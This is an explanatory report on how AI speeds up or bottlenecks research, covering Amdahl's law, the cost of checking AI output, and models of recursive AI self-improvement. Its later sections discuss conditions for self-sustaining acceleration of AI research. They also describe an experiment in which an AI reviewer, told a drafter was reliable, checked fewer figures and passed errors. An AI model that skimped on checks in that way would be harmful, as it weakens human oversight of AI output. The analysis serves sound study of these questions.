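Some of the extra activity may have gone into better software, which would not show up in a count of releases. But better software should eventually attract more users, and downloads did not keep up. If total downloads had stayed the same, the average release would have had 23% fewer downloads. The number of people looking for new software is limited, and AI doesn't obviously increase it.

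The two studies are compatible. He and colleagues measured an early step, where AI seems to help a lot, and Demirer and colleagues found that the gain shrinks at each later step. Likewise, a laboratory that doubles its output of analysis code should not expect twice as many findings.

### Scientists' time and preprints

Records as detailed as OpenAI's don't exist for science as a whole, so researchers have relied on surveys and counts of papers. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that among those who said AI saves them time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

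The survey team concludes that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones. This matches the Purdue runs, in which agents wrote drafts faster than two people could review them.

The 46% covers only scientists who said they save time. If they were 70% of the sample, those who spend much of the saved time on checking would be about 32% of all the scientists. The scientists also estimated both the time saved and the time spent checking themselves, and someone who overestimates the time saved will underestimate the share that goes on checking. Random error is a smaller problem, at roughly four percentage points either way or somewhat more. Google sells AI tools to scientists, so it has an interest in reports of saved time, but the finding about checking does little to promote those tools, which makes it a little more credible.

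The survey answers don't show how much checking is enough. A scientist who spends almost none of the saved time checking AI's work may have found tasks where it rarely makes mistakes, or may be missing the mistakes, and would give the same survey answer either way.

Other studies link AI use with 36–60% more preprints (papers posted publicly before peer review). Writing takes researchers a lot of time, especially in a second language, so language models could plausibly cause an increase of this size. But scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already have been more productive or more eager to publish.

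The way a study identifies AI users can also create a link between AI use and output. Suppose it looks for telltale wording and wrongly flags 5% of papers written without AI. Someone who posts one such paper has a 5% chance of being labelled a user, but someone who posts ten has about a 40% chance. The labelled users would then be more prolific on average even if AI had no effect. Comparing each author's output before and after they started using AI avoids part of this problem, although a person might start using it because they have several papers to finish.

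Even if AI caused the whole increase in preprints, findings may not have increased as much. A researcher can divide one study into two papers, or write up a weak result that would once have gone unpublished. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that peer review assumes authors have checked their own work before sharing it. If authors post 50% more papers without spending more time on checking, each paper gets a third less checking time, and reviewers have to catch more of the mistakes.

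## What partial automation adds up to in theory

AI often speeds up a single task far more than it speeds up delivery of the finished product, as the studies of code changes and software releases found. Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose the rust study takes 100 days: 60 for reading, planning, analysis and writing, 10 for handling the plates, and 30 for leaving them to soak. If agents do the 60 days' work ten times as fast and don't affect the rest, the study takes 46 days (6 + 40), so it is 2.2 times as fast.

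In general, let the original time be 1, and let a share s of the work become k times as fast. That share now takes s/k and the rest still takes 1 − s, so the whole becomes this many times as fast:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is 0.6 and k is 10. As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero, so the overall speedup can't exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to parallel computing in 1967.

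If the chemist spends 10 days checking the agents' work, the study takes 56 days and the gain falls to 1.8. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a real case from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times as fast as experts, but the time experts need to review the output limits GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6. The benchmark's paper puts the speed-up between 1.12 and 1.39 when experts also redo the work that fails.

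The formula can also be used to find the speed-up needed to save a given amount of time. To halve the length of the rust study, agents would have to do their 60 days' work six times as fast. If their share were less than half of the study, no speed-up would be enough. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI companies would likewise have to much more than double the speed of research work to double overall progress, because faster research doesn't directly supply more chips or data.

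### Swapping stages and running studies side by side

The formula assumes that every study needs a fixed amount of work at each stage and that the stages happen one after another. Relaxing either assumption can raise the gain above the ceiling of 2.5.

With 20 extra days of statistical modelling, the chemist could perhaps stop the soaking after 10 days instead of 30 and predict the final amount of rust. This swap saves no time without agents, but they cut the extra modelling to 2 days, so the whole study takes 28 days, which makes it 3.6 times as fast as the original. The swap works only if the prediction is accurate enough to replace the measurement.

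The chemist can also run other studies while the plates soak. Each study used to take 70 days of the chemist's time. If agents do 60 days of that work without supervision, the chemist spends 10 days on each study and can finish seven times as many, although each still takes 46 days from start to finish. If the chemist also spends 10 days checking each study, they can finish 3.5 times as many as before.

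More output doesn't help once the people and tools that check it are fully occupied. Wang (2026) points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that chip-design agents can generate more variants than engineers and testing tools can inspect. The number of accepted changes can then fall, presumably because weak variants take up checking time that good ones need.

### The cost of a useful result

When most candidates are wrong, someone has to pay for checking the failures too. If each candidate costs g to generate and c to check, N candidates cost N × (g + c). If a share u of them is useful, they yield N × u useful results, so each useful result costs

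(g + c) / u

In the Erdős screening, 13 of the 200 graded solutions were correct and meaningful, so u is 0.065. With invented costs of $5 for generating a solution and $500 for an expert to check it, each useful result costs about $7,800.

| Change | Generating | Checking | Useful share | Cost of a useful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $500 | 6.5% | $7,769 |
| Generating is ten times cheaper | $0.50 | $500 | 6.5% | $7,700 |
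| Checking is ten times cheaper | $5 | $50 | 6.5% | $846 |
| The useful share doubles | $5 | $500 | 13% | $3,885 |
| A cheaper but weaker model | $0.50 | $500 | 5% | $10,010 |

A tenfold cut in the cost of generation saves less than 1%, while the same cut in the cost of checking saves 89%. A cheaper model can raise the total cost, as in the last row, because experts then have to check more failures for each success. When a proof assistant or a scoring program checks candidates for a cent each, a useful result costs about $77, nearly all of it for generation. FunSearch could afford a million samples because checking them cost so little.

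Even an unreliable filter can save a lot. A model judge might cost $5 per candidate, keep 90% of the useful ones and reject 80% of the rest. Of 200 candidates, it would pass about 12 useful ones and 37 others to the experts, and lose one or two useful ones. Each useful result would cost about $2,300.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

In AI research, faster work can produce a better model, which then speeds up the next round of research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this loop:

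1. Researchers and AI models find better training methods.
2. These methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so reaching a given level of capability takes less computing.
3. The same chips can therefore train a more capable model.
4. That model contributes more to the search for better methods.

Working against the loop, improvements usually get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or chips. In their model this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

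| Quantity | How they measure it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort | 1, because each roughly triples every year |
| Effect of capability on research | Proportional rise in research effort for each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | Unknown |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | Index points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1 | 6.5 |

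Each extra index point therefore has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For example, doubling efficiency raises the index by 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points. With a return to research of 1, keeping up the same rate of improvement then takes twice the research effort. If the better model less than doubles research effort, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

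To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the older model's time found no clear productivity gain for engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by nearly 50%, but it would need to rise by 100%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening.

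The 9% is probably too high as an average, because engineers reported the fourfold gain themselves and it covers only their own tasks. If those tasks were 60% of research work and the rest got no faster, the overall gain under the bottleneck formula would be 1.8-fold, or about 4% per point.

But the current rate could be higher than the average. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought all of it, the current rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold. OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that the effect is growing.

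The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold rise. With that estimate, if research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

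An acceleration could also stop early. If training depends on two processes and AI improves only one, the other eventually accounts for nearly all the cost, as in the bottleneck formula. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast. Models might improve rapidly at tasks that are easy to check, including parts of AI research, without improving much at others.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a second loop, in which economic growth pays for more research. In one simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and does 5% of research in other sectors. The simulation shows what full automation might lead to and does not estimate how close it is.

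METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before doesn't show the loop has become self-sustaining. Progress can double in speed and then stay at the new rate, and Anthropic was also adding computing power. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles that would slow progress over the next year. It also said AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

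A randomised trial could show that Cunningham and colleagues are wrong about the current strength of the loop. A company would give some research teams a newer model and others an older one, with equal computing power, and compare how much each group improved training efficiency. If the models were three points apart, the threshold would be a research productivity gain of about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues include this kind of trial in their list of data they would like from AI companies.

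### Human effort and the new part of the work

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that people's effort stays in proportion to the part of a task that is new to the agent. In his model, a task consists of E decisions. A share n of them is new, so a person has to say what they want. Checking, correcting and dividing up the work takes a further amount a per decision:

human effort = (n + a) × E

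If n is 0.10 and a is 0.05, a task of 1,000 decisions takes 150 units of human effort, and one of 2,000 takes 300. A better agent might cut the human effort per decision from 0.15 to 0.05, but doubling the number of decisions would still double the total.

Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows directly from his assumptions. The argument therefore depends on how well they describe research:

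| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Each decision needs its own instruction | One general instruction may settle many decisions |
| A decision is either new or routine | An agent may get some of the new decisions right |
| People have to inspect the output | A proof assistant or test program may check it |
| People know what they want from the start | They may work it out as results arrive, which takes more effort |
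| The agent doesn't learn during the task | It may need less help as it goes on |

Learning could make the largest difference. If the chance of needing help on decision number t fell to 1/t, a task of 1,000 decisions would need help about 7.5 times on average, and a task of 2,000 decisions only about 8.2 times.

The August result on the zeta function's zeros counts against this argument, because the mathematics was new and the person supplied only a short request. Liang concedes that agents may avoid the bottleneck in fields with formal checks. His argument is more convincing for open-ended studies like the shadow evaluations, where agents chose poor directions.

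Researchers could test whether human hours grow in proportion to the amount of work. They would give agents small and large projects with the same share of new decisions and record the human hours needed for an acceptable result. If twice the work took much less than twice the hours, the relationship would not be proportional. Experts would have to label the decisions as new or routine before the agents started. Otherwise, anyone defending the model could relabel whatever the agents managed alone as routine.

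### Whether agents will take over judgement and checking

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that agents could in principle review research as well as people, or better. They think that people who plan to remain the reviewers are betting that agents will stop improving. In their Purdue runs, agents found and corrected every error they know of before a person had looked at the work, though nobody knows how many errors remain.

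Agents' judgement also appears to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 Claude models. If this continues, the slow share in the bottleneck formula will shrink and checking will take less effort. Physical steps would still limit the speedup. If agents and robots did everything else in the rust study instantly, the plates would still soak for 30 days, and the study would be at most 3.3 times as fast.

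Agents that check other agents can also trust them too much. Lijo had a model check short briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The experiment used only one reviewing model, but it suggests that a drafter's good reputation can make automatic checking worse.

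Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. They expect agents to take over review, but that expectation would look wrong if, through several generations of models, the error rate stayed higher than that of comparable work reviewed by people.

Such audits need a lot of expert time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted claims are wrong, experts would have to check about 300 claims without finding an error. Gusev and Bernal Neira use an estimate of three working days per paper for their own backlog. At that rate, if each claim were a full paper, one audit would take about 900 working days. It would probably take far fewer checks to show only that agents miss no more errors than human reviewers do, because human reviewers miss so many.
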